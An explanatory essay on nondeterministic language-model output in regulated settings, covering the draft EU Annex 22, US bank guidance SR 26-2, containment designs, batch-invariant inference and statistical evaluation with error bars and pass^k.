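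Critics of exclusion can reply that repeatable models also make mistakes on untested inputs, so the manufacturer has to estimate an error rate either way. If the test cases are a fair sample of future ones, running each case once estimates the average error rate equally well for both kinds of model. The argument for exclusion is therefore weak when the average error rate is what matters, but much stronger when the system must handle a particular case correctly every time, such as catching a known dangerous defect.

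### The draft EU rules for medicines

The clearest example of exclusion is a draft annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. The European Commission consulted on it in July 2025 with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. *Annex 22* covers "critical applications", those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models (models that do not learn during use) that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft concludes that this rules out generative AI and large language models. In non-critical work, qualified staff must be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use.

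Under the draft, a manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance, using measures such as sensitivity, the share of real defects that the model catches. These criteria must be at least as high as the standard the existing process achieves. A permitted model may therefore miss some defects, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same input. This consistency makes its errors easier to investigate but not less frequent.

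The consultant Brian Drapeau thinks language models raise wider problems. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies four of the draft's controls that would be hard to apply to them:

- A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- When a model explains its answer, the explanation is more output and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
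- A high token probability does not mean that a statement is true.
- The provider of a hosted model can change it, so the manufacturer may be unable to keep it in the state it tested.

All four problems would remain even if the model gave identical output on every run. They support keeping language models out of critical manufacturing, but they also suggest that repeatability is the wrong criterion. If a manufacturer made a language model exactly repeatable, the model would meet the draft's requirement for identical outputs, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

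Industry has pressed for a looser rule. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. At a February meeting, industry associations asked the European Medicines Agency to allow generative AI in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework", and the regulators replied that they had no position yet, according to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026). In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of inspectors, discussed the comments in an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafting group had to decide whether it could base the rule on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety instead of on whether its output is deterministic.

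EMA held an expert workshop on that question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions EMA put to the experts. Several concern guardrails, automatic checks that block or flag unsuitable inputs and outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked how the annex could accommodate models whose output varies, how manufacturers should validate models that keep learning during use, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

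EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from the trade federation EFPIA and two professional bodies, PDA and ISPE, so the workshop's answers may lean towards permitting variable output in critical work. However, EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

EMA expects the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to be public yet. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In February EMA had expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027.

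### Variable processes that manufacturers already accept

Opponents of the ban point out that medicine manufacturers already rely on staff whose performance is highly variable. Inspectors miss some defects in containers of sterile medicine, and the same inspector may reject a container in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. Klimas's *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output* describes how the industry handles this variation with the Knapp method. Inspectors repeatedly examine a set of test containers to establish each container's probability of rejection. A machine can replace the inspectors if it does at least as well as they do. Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, also cites visual inspection as a variable process that companies validate statistically.

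Klimas would treat AI similarly. A manufacturer would build test cases to expose failures, set limits based on the harm each failure could do, and periodically requalify the model, as it does its operators. Such limits depend on statistical acceptance tests, which are also central to the argument for tolerances.

The comparison shows that GMP does not require identical results from every critical process, but it doesn't show that a language model would pass the test. A tired inspector misses defects on one shift, while a bad model update affects every production line that uses the model at the same time. Klimas accepts that unexpected behaviour in AI can be "more abrupt, more systemic, and harder to anticipate". An inspector also has a narrower task, which is to accept or reject a container. A model that reviews investigation reports can fail in many more ways, and the test set may not include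 them all.

Klimas also accepts that some uses may have to stay off limits, such as irreversible, high-impact decisions to release a batch and fully autonomous controls with no independent check. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many uses to exclude.

### US banks: outside the guidance, but not banned

US banking regulators also left generative AI out of their guidance on models, but they did not tell banks to avoid it. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's general guidance on model risk since April 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

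A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. They promised a request for information on the subject, but it is unclear whether they have issued one.

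SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 leaves a gap for systems that combine a language model with fixed rules, because it also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a US bank used a simple word list to check a language model's labels, the guidance would cover neither the model nor the list. The bank could still use the guidance's methods, including comparing outputs with real outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and monitoring products bought from vendors.

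The two exclusions also have different reasons. The EU drafters object to variable output, which may always be a feature of generative models, whereas the novelty that the US agencies cite will fade with time.

### What exclusion gives up

Banning a model means losing whatever it would have contributed. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, suggest using language models to review batch records, handle complaints and support equipment maintenance. They expect more consistent assessments across sites and fewer unnecessary investigations, but they do not measure either.

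A ban also leaves the existing process in place, and Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a ban protects patients or exposes them to more mistakes. Where a failure would be serious and hard to detect, a regulator can still reasonably ask the manufacturer for the evidence before allowing the model to be used.

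"Critical" work is also hard to define. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) went to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer in Michigan, on 2 April. According to BioPharm International (2026), the firm told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. These documents determine how staff make the medicine, so drafting them can be critical even if it sounds like office work. The FDA objected that the firm had not properly reviewed the documents before use, but did not object to the use of AI as such, so its position is closer to containment than to exclusion.

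### How containment works

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give the most explicit design for containment. They let the model vary inside a "controlled variation space" and check the result before anything outside that space can depend on it. They wrote the design for software development, but it can also be applied to the bank's complaints:

1. The process starts from a record that the bank has accepted, here the complaint as it arrived, without a label.
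2. Before the model runs, the bank decides which properties of the output matter and what conditions they must meet. It also records the prompt, the model version, the settings and any tools the model may use.
3. The model runs. Its reasoning, tool calls and proposed label are working material, and nobody acts on them yet.
4. An exit check compares the relevant properties with the conditions. The check can combine fixed rules, tests and human approval.
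5. If the label passes, it becomes the official one and the next step starts from it. If it fails, the complaint stays unlabelled until the bank runs the model again or gives the complaint to a person.
6. The bank stores the starting record, what the model did, the result of the check and the accepted label, so that an auditor can see why the label took effect.

The second step can be written precisely. Let y be an output and π(y) the properties of it that matter. Two outputs y and y′ are equivalent if

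π(y) = π(y′)

and the exit check accepts y only if π(y) satisfies the conditions, C. For the bank, π keeps the label and discards the wording of the explanation. Two runs that both produce "escalate" for differently worded reasons are then equivalent. The bank fixes π and C before the run, and the model must have no means of changing them.

Mandl and colleagues place a check wherever a difference between runs could affect later steps or the outside world, so not every call to the model needs one. If the assistant could email the customer, for example, the check would have to come before the email is sent, because the bank cannot take it back.

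Several coding tools already contain variable output, according to a comparison of vendors' documentation from October 2026. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes. OpenAI's Codex requires approval before it makes a tool call marked as destructive.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical example and did not run an experiment. In the example, a coding agent adds a check on international bank account numbers to a payment system, in three runs under seven exit conditions. In the first run, the agent writes the check itself and passes. In the second, it uses a software library that is not on the approved list, so the exit check rejects the change. In the third, it writes different code that does the same job, and the result counts as equivalent to the first.

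The example also shows a weakness of the exit check, which cannot catch a difference that nobody thought to specify. If the requirement does not mention account numbers in lowercase letters, one accepted version may allow them while another rejects them.

In the closest measurements, which Mandl and colleagues summarise, Dhage ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. Limiting the agent to set stages, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects on agreement between runs. When Dhage also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before allowing any tool use, most configurations became fully reproducible. This is good evidence that a check can reduce variation, though consistent runs can still be wrong.

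### What a fixed rule can catch

Suppose the bank's exit check accepts only the labels "escalate" and "routine". At temperature 1, the assistant gives the rent complaint the invalid label "refer" in 9% of runs and the wrong label "routine" in 24%. The check would stop the first error but not the second. If the bank reran the model after each rejection until it got a valid label, the dangerous error would become slightly more common, because some reruns would return "routine". The complaint would then end up with that label 27% of the time. Sending rejected cases to a person would avoid this increase.

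A rule about content would do better. The bank could bar the label "routine" for any complaint containing a word such as "rent", "mortgage", "eviction" or "heating". That would protect the customer in the example on every run, but not a customer who writes that she will be sleeping in her car by Friday. It would also needlessly escalate a dispute over a heating engineer's invoice.

Mandl and colleagues recommend using language models mainly where checking a result takes much less effort than producing it. Code often qualifies, because a team can run its existing tests on whatever the agent writes. Sorting complaints by urgency is a poor fit, because checking the result reliably would mean judging each complaint again.

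They combine this criterion with whether the effect of an output is reversible:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible effect** | Wide freedom for the model, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with sampling or later review |
| **Irreversible effect** | Little freedom, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no language model |

The assistant's two labels belong in different cells. If it escalates a complaint by mistake, a senior handler reads it the same day and can send it back, so the error is easy to find and reverse. If it wrongly marks a complaint "routine", nobody may notice until the rent is overdue. The bank could therefore let the assistant escalate complaints by itself but require a person to confirm every "routine" label. Since the assistant escalated 31% of the old complaints in the bank's test, staff would still have to read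 about 69% of them, and the bank would lose much of the saving.

Running each complaint several times is cheaper. If the bank escalated the rent complaint whenever any of five runs returned "escalate", the chance of missing it would fall from 33% to about 0.4%, well within the bank's limit of one failure in 100. But there would be more false alarms. A harmless complaint that the assistant escalates in 10% of single runs would reach a senior handler 41% of the time. Extra runs also wouldn't catch a serious complaint that the assistant marks "routine" every time.

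Bechmann and Albrechtsen also mention the option of storing each answer and returning it whenever the same input arrives again. A complaint resubmitted on Tuesday would then receive Monday's label. But the first label would still come from a random draw, and if it was wrong, resubmitting the complaint would no longer correct it.

### When the reviewer misses the error

Where no rule can check the content, containment depends on people. In a Pharmaceutical Online column on human oversight, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool assigned risk levels to deviations (departures from a manufacturer's procedures). The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Months later, a review of results by site showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data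 from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low scores when it did not find terms from its training data.

This is one consultant's account, without figures, but it shows how a consistent error can get past a conscientious reviewer. The staff reviewed cases one at a time, so they missed a pattern that was visible only across many. The bank could look for similar patterns by comparing the share of complaints marked "routine" across branches, products or customers' first languages.

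Human review also catches fewer errors than its tested accuracy suggests if reviewers struggle with the same cases as the model. Suppose the assistant wrongly marks 50 urgent complaints "routine" in a year, and the reviewer caught 90% of errors in a test. The bank would expect to miss five. If 30 of the 50 also look routine to a person, and the reviewer catches only half of those but 90% of the rest, the bank would miss 17.

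Using a second language model as a reviewer has a similar weakness. Bechmann and Albrechtsen warn that the two models can have overlapping vulnerabilities, and recommend using a model as judge only to supplement other controls. Mandl and colleagues add that this makes the exit check variable too, and leave open the question of when such a check can be reliable.

Under the draft Annex 22, a manufacturer that tests a permitted model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision must monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. Drapeau suggests testing reviewers on specific failures, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The bank could add known urgent complaints to a batch that the reviewer expects to be routine, much as manufacturers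 use containers with known defects to test inspectors.

Reading only a sample would take far less staff time. If staff read a random tenth of the complaints marked "routine", the bank could estimate how often the assistant mislabels them, but it would find only about one in ten of the customers whose urgent complaints were waiting in the ordinary queue.

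## The case for making output exactly repeatable

Containment limits what a model's output can affect but lets the output vary. Other engineers want to make the system exactly repeatable, so that they can test and investigate a language model much as they do ordinary software.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, argue that automated tests need identical output because otherwise a team cannot tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. They add that firms in finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response for an audit. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, also list safety audits as a use for repeatable output, along with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation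 for vLLM, a popular open-source program that serves language models, recommends repeatable output for debugging, testing and validation.

Suppose the bank's assistant were exactly repeatable and had marked the rent complaint "routine". An employee could resubmit the complaint, get "routine" again, and edit one instruction at a time until the label changed. A single run would confirm that the fix worked for that complaint. An auditor could re-run the decision months later and check that the system had produced the label on file.

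### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, which means that the order of an addition can affect its result. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025):

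(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is so small compared with 1e20. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, gives exactly the same result each time, but the result changes when the size of the job changes. Thinking Machines Lab uses these findings to show that the main cause of varying output is not the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many processors finish, although this is a common explanation.

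A shared server processes requests in batches, which grow when other customers keep it busy. The software divides the additions among the processors in whatever way is fastest for the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone in its batch, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it is one of four requests, a single processor adds the numbers in order, computing ((a + b) + c) + d.

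Suppose a customer sends the same request twice, and the server is busier the second time. Each time, the computer adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, keeping only three significant digits. The first time, it processes the request alone and adds the numbers in pairs. Here 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000 and 4 + 4 makes 8, so the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The second time, it processes the request in a larger batch and adds the numbers one at a time. The running total rounds back to 1,000 after each addition, so the final total is 1,000.

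Real rounding errors are much smaller and usually leave the same token in first place, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question at temperature zero. Where the answers diverged, one computation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

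Cooper and colleagues measured how often such near-ties occur. At about 1% of positions, the scores of the two leading tokens were within 0.1, which makes the leader at most 11% more probable than the runner-up. Moving to a different type of GPU changed that gap by a median of 0.063 at the 16-bit precision that most servers use. In the rent complaint, "escalate" leads "routine" by one point, so at temperature zero these errors would almost never change the label if it were the first token, but a reasoning model writes a long text before the label.

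If p is the chance that a given token flips and L is the number of tokens, the chance that two answers differ somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For small gaps, the share of positions is roughly proportional to the size of the gap. About 0.6% of positions therefore have a gap under 0.063, and since only half of the shifts favour the runner-up, p is about 0.003. Two 100-token answers would differ about 26% of the time, and two 1,000-token answers about 95%. This is a rough estimate, and the full calculation typically overstated the measured rate by about half. In the tests, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and benchmark.

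### The thousand-run experiment

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of batch size by sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

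He then replaced the routines that add up long lists of numbers with versions that are batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Zhao and colleagues give a formal definition. Let Fₙ(X)ᵢ be the result for the request in position i of a batch X that contains n requests. The routine F is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j. In other words, identical requests get identical results even in different batches.

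Most of the work is making the software split each sum the same way every time. The attention step, which relates each token to the earlier ones, may have to add up 1,000 items. A standard routine might divide them into four blocks of 250 when the server is quiet and a different number of blocks when it is busy. The batch-invariant version always uses blocks of 256, with the remaining 232 items in a last block, so the order of addition stays the same.

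With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. Changing only the order of addition removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that the order caused it. The test used one prompt on one model, so it cannot show how often answers vary in general.

The repair made the server slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention routine took 42. He had done little to optimise the code.

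### More digits or a fixed order

Rounding errors also shrink if the computer keeps more digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit format, with the 32-bit format FP32. For one reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of answers differed in at least one place between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

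Their best-known figure comes from a competition test, on which the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. This figure is less reliable than it looks because the test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32.

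FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

Cooper and colleagues calculate that ten times the precision gives one-tenth as many flips but never eliminates them. With LayerCast, up to 0.5% of problems still gave different text on different GPU types, because each type adds numbers in its own order. Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, uses the same order on every GPU for most of the calculation. It removed the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The only remaining difference was one token in one problem, and it did not change the final answer.

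These results matter for audits because an auditor who re-runs a decision on a different type of GPU may get different text even if nobody has tampered with the system. A mismatch is evidence of a problem only if the method guarantees identical output on both machines.

### What repeatable serving costs now

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable modes based on batch-invariant routines. These modes slow down every request in a batch, including those that do not need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues served 11 requests at once with SGLang and measured 931 tokens per second in the standard mode. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, all of them had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

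Researchers have since published several ways to reduce this cost:

- **LLM-42** generates tokens at full speed and then recalculates them in groups of fixed size, so the order of addition in the check never changes. If a token does not match, the server discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. Developers request this for individual calls.
- **CoRun** keeps the fast routines but always gives them a batch of the same size. It handles each prompt alone, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests while the model writes its answers.
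- **Detent**, by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, also keeps many of the fast routines. It fixes in advance the few values that would otherwise make the software choose a different routine for a different batch.

| Method | Measured speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, according to Xin and colleagues | Slows every request |
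| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second in the 11-request test, according to Gond and colleagues | Costs more as more requests need repeatable output |
| CoRun | 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's repeatable mode, according to Zhao and colleagues | Wasteful when the server has few requests |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, according to Xin and colleagues | Needs tuning for each kind of workload |

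The designers of each method measured its speed themselves, and their results sometimes conflict. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 beat SGLang's repeatable mode in all but one of their workloads, even when every request needed repeatable output. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 under that condition and found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's repeatable mode. The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. In the CoRun team's tests, LLM-42 discarded about 18% of tokens on one small model but 45% on a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Gond and colleagues tested only one model, which has eight billion parameters.

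Detent's figures suggest that exact repetition no longer has to be expensive for an organisation that runs its own servers and has a steady workload. It would also prevent changes like those Xin and colleagues measured with SGLang's standard settings, where a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

Much of this work is meant to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. If the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, training can collapse. Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues both report stable training once the probabilities match exactly. Developers therefore have reasons unrelated to audits to keep improving these tools.

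### Checking the guarantee

A mode described as deterministic may not be repeatable in every situation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that besides changing the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began the same way. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention routines, under four such changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations of server software and routine gave identical scores in every comparison, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every type of test.

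A mismatch meant that at least one score differed in at least one bit, which often would not change the text. An operator that relies on exact repetition should still test the model and settings it will use. Vosti, the serving software that Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. They also supply a computer-checked proof that it meets their definition. Vosti was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's.

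The tests can also be narrow. Zhao and colleagues checked CoRun on 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. The answers about Feynman did not diverge until token 103, so comparing only the text of the first eight tokens would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues also compared the tokens' probabilities exactly, which makes their test stronger than a text comparison, and they argue mathematically that the method works for answers of any length.

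Even a sound guarantee of repeatability applies only to a fixed configuration. CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes to the hardware, software version, number format or number of GPUs that share the model. To reproduce a decision two years later, the bank would have to preserve all of these, along with the model and the complete input.

### Repeatable errors

Exactly repeatable output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be fully deterministic under their definition and still produce output that differs from what its designers intended.

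Supporters can accept this and still want repeatable output, because it lets anyone with the same configuration reproduce an error once one person has seen it. The bank can then add that case to a permanent test set.

Mandl and colleagues object that whether outputs are identical is the wrong question, because only some differences affect later steps. The Feynman answers support them, since the first difference between the 80 versions was harmless (Queens is part of New York City). But an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong label can't ignore small differences, because a one-word change early in the model's reasoning may have caused the error.

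### What a single output can hide

Joshi and colleagues make the broadest objection. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and that reducing the range to one output per prompt hides information evaluators need. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed substantially more often when the researchers paraphrased or reordered it. Rare dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompt. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also lost accuracy at temperature zero, because every line was the same.

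The bank's assistant shows how this could mislead a tester. At temperature zero, it escalates the rent complaint on every run and passes the test. If the bank then deploys it at temperature 1, it fails to escalate that complaint 33 times in 100. The test was repeatable, but it measured a different configuration from the one in use. If the bank also used temperature zero in production, the result would hold for that exact complaint, but it would not show how close the decision was.

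Much of the objection is about temperature zero, but exact repetition does not require it. CoRun and SGLang can repeat a random draw if the operator supplies the same seed. The bank could run the complaint at temperature 1 with seeds 1 to 100 and see about 33 failures. If seed 17 gave "routine", an engineer could reproduce that failure every time by reusing the seed. Voting methods can also be repeated exactly, because each line of reasoning can have its own seed.

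The objection still applies to a team that tests once with one seed. That team would have about a two in three chance of seeing "escalate" and might never learn about the other outcomes. Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes a successful attack reliable. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time, which helps both the attacker and the engineer trying to stop the attack.

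### Different wording

Exact repeatability guarantees the same output only when the input is identical, and customers rarely send the bank the same text twice. If one customer writes that she "can't pay the rent" and another that he is "behind with the landlord", an exactly repeatable assistant could escalate the first complaint every time and never the second.

Inputs can also change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so when a set of tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed. The date change alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between GPU types in runs that would otherwise have matched, which looked like a hardware fault. The researchers held the date constant for their experiments. A bank that wants to repeat a run needs the complete text that reached the model, including anything its own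 software added.

Repeatability makes the effect of wording easier to measure. If the assistant always gives the same text the same label, and a reworded complaint gets a different one, the rewording must have caused the change. If the assistant's labels for the same text vary between runs, staff would have to run each version many times to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

### Hosted models

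A deployer that calls a hosted model cannot turn on most of these methods, because only the server's operator can. An operator of vLLM can turn on batch invariance with one setting if the server has a suitable NVIDIA chip. There is also a version for some of Huawei's Ascend chips.

Providers have promised much less than exact repeatability. Microsoft offers "best effort" repeatability with a seed, and Google Cloud describes its output as "mostly deterministic", but neither guarantees identical text. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI warned in its 2024 documentation that identical requests could produce slightly different outputs, and promised only "mostly consistent" behaviour.

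A seed alone cannot guarantee identical output, because it fixes the random draw but not the probabilities. Suppose a system labels a complaint "escalate" or "routine", and the software chooses "escalate" whenever the random number is below that label's probability. If the seed produces 0.665 and the probability is 0.67, the software chooses "escalate". If a busier server shifts the probability to 0.66, the same seed gives "routine".

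Providers could do more to make output repeatable. Gond and colleagues expect only a small fraction of requests to need repeatable output, and with LLM-42 the provider would bear the cost mainly for those requests. A bank could ask in its contract for repeatable output when it may later have to justify a decision. The provider would also have to keep the old model, software and type of GPU available for as long as the bank might need to re-run the decision. If the bank only needs to prove which label the customer received, storing the original output is much cheaper.

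## The case for measuring the spread of outputs and setting tolerances

Most deployers cannot make a hosted model exactly repeatable, and a repeatable model can still treat two wordings of the same complaint differently. A third group of engineers and statisticians accepts that outputs vary and measures the variation. Under this approach, an organisation runs the system many times, estimates how often it fails, states how uncertain that estimate is, and compares the result with a limit it set before the test. This approach closely fits the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act.

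AI developers were slow to adopt long-established statistical methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that developers tended to highlight the highest score on a test without checking whether the lead could be noise. Miller recommends treating every test of a language model as an experiment and reporting its margin of error.

### How precise a test score is

Chance affects a test score in two ways. The test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and the model might answer the same question differently on another run. If a test has n independently chosen questions and the model answers each one K times, the variance of the average score is

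(B + W / K) / n

B is the between-question variance, which is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. W is the average within-question variance, which is large when the model's success on a single question changes from run to run. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. A range of about two standard errors either side of the score contains the true average in roughly 95% of tests.

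Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model answers 50 of them correctly in every run and each of the other 50 correctly in 80% of runs, so its average is 90%. The two success rates, 1 and 0.8, each differ from the average by 0.1, so B is 0.1², or 0.01. A question with success rate p has a within-question variance of p(1 − p). This is 0 for the first 50 questions and 0.16 for the other 50, so W, the average, is 0.08.

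With one run per question, the variance is (0.01 + 0.08) / 100 = 0.0009 and the standard error is 0.030. With eight runs, the variance is (0.01 + 0.01) / 100 = 0.0002 and the standard error is 0.014. The first team would report 90% give or take 6 percentage points, and the second 90% give or take 3.

Each additional run per question reduces the standard error by less than the one before. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error in this example could not fall below 0.010, because the result would still depend on which questions happened to be chosen. Miller works through a case in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

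A team can also make its score look more precise than it is by treating eight runs on each of 100 questions as 800 independent answers. In the example, that would give a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.014. Miller's method avoids this by averaging the runs for each question first, then calculating the standard error across the 100 averages.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises teams not to test at temperature zero unless they want to study the model at that temperature, even though sampling causes much of the within-question variance.

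If a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls to zero, but B triples to 1/4. A single run at temperature 1 has the same total variance, because 1/12 and 1/6 add up to 1/4. Switching to temperature zero therefore gains the team no precision, and the team can no longer improve the estimate by repeating questions.

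Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the success rates range from one third to 1. The average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero, so a team that tested at zero and deployed at 1 would overestimate the model's average success rate.

When a model answers a question in a single token, Miller prefers to read the probability of the correct token directly, which eliminates W. Repeated runs are the main remaining option for reasoning models and for hosted models that do not provide token probabilities.

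### Choosing the number of questions

A team that wants to compare two versions of a system can calculate in advance how many questions it needs. Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Versions usually find the same questions hard, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. The number of questions needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + W₁ / K₁ + W₂ / K₂) / δ²

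Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two versions' success rates. W₁ and W₂ are the versions' within-question variances, and K₁ and K₂ are their numbers of runs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

Miller uses this formula to calculate that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions when there is no variation between runs. The calculation sets ω² at 1/9, but under the conditions Miller describes (both versions' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5), ω² is 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough. Most deployers have far fewer questions than either figure. With only 198 questions and runs that vary as in the earlier example, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference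 of about 13 points with one run per question and about 7 with ten.

### Success on every run

The model in the 100-question test succeeded 90% of the time overall because it was perfect on half the questions and unsteady on the rest. Another model might succeed in 90% of runs on every question. A measure called pass^k, read "pass to the power k", separates them. It is the chance that k runs of the same question all succeed, averaged over the questions:

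pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

For the first model, pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, or 58%. For the second, it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is almost 100% for both models at k = 8. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but the bank needs pass^k because it acts on every label the assistant gives.

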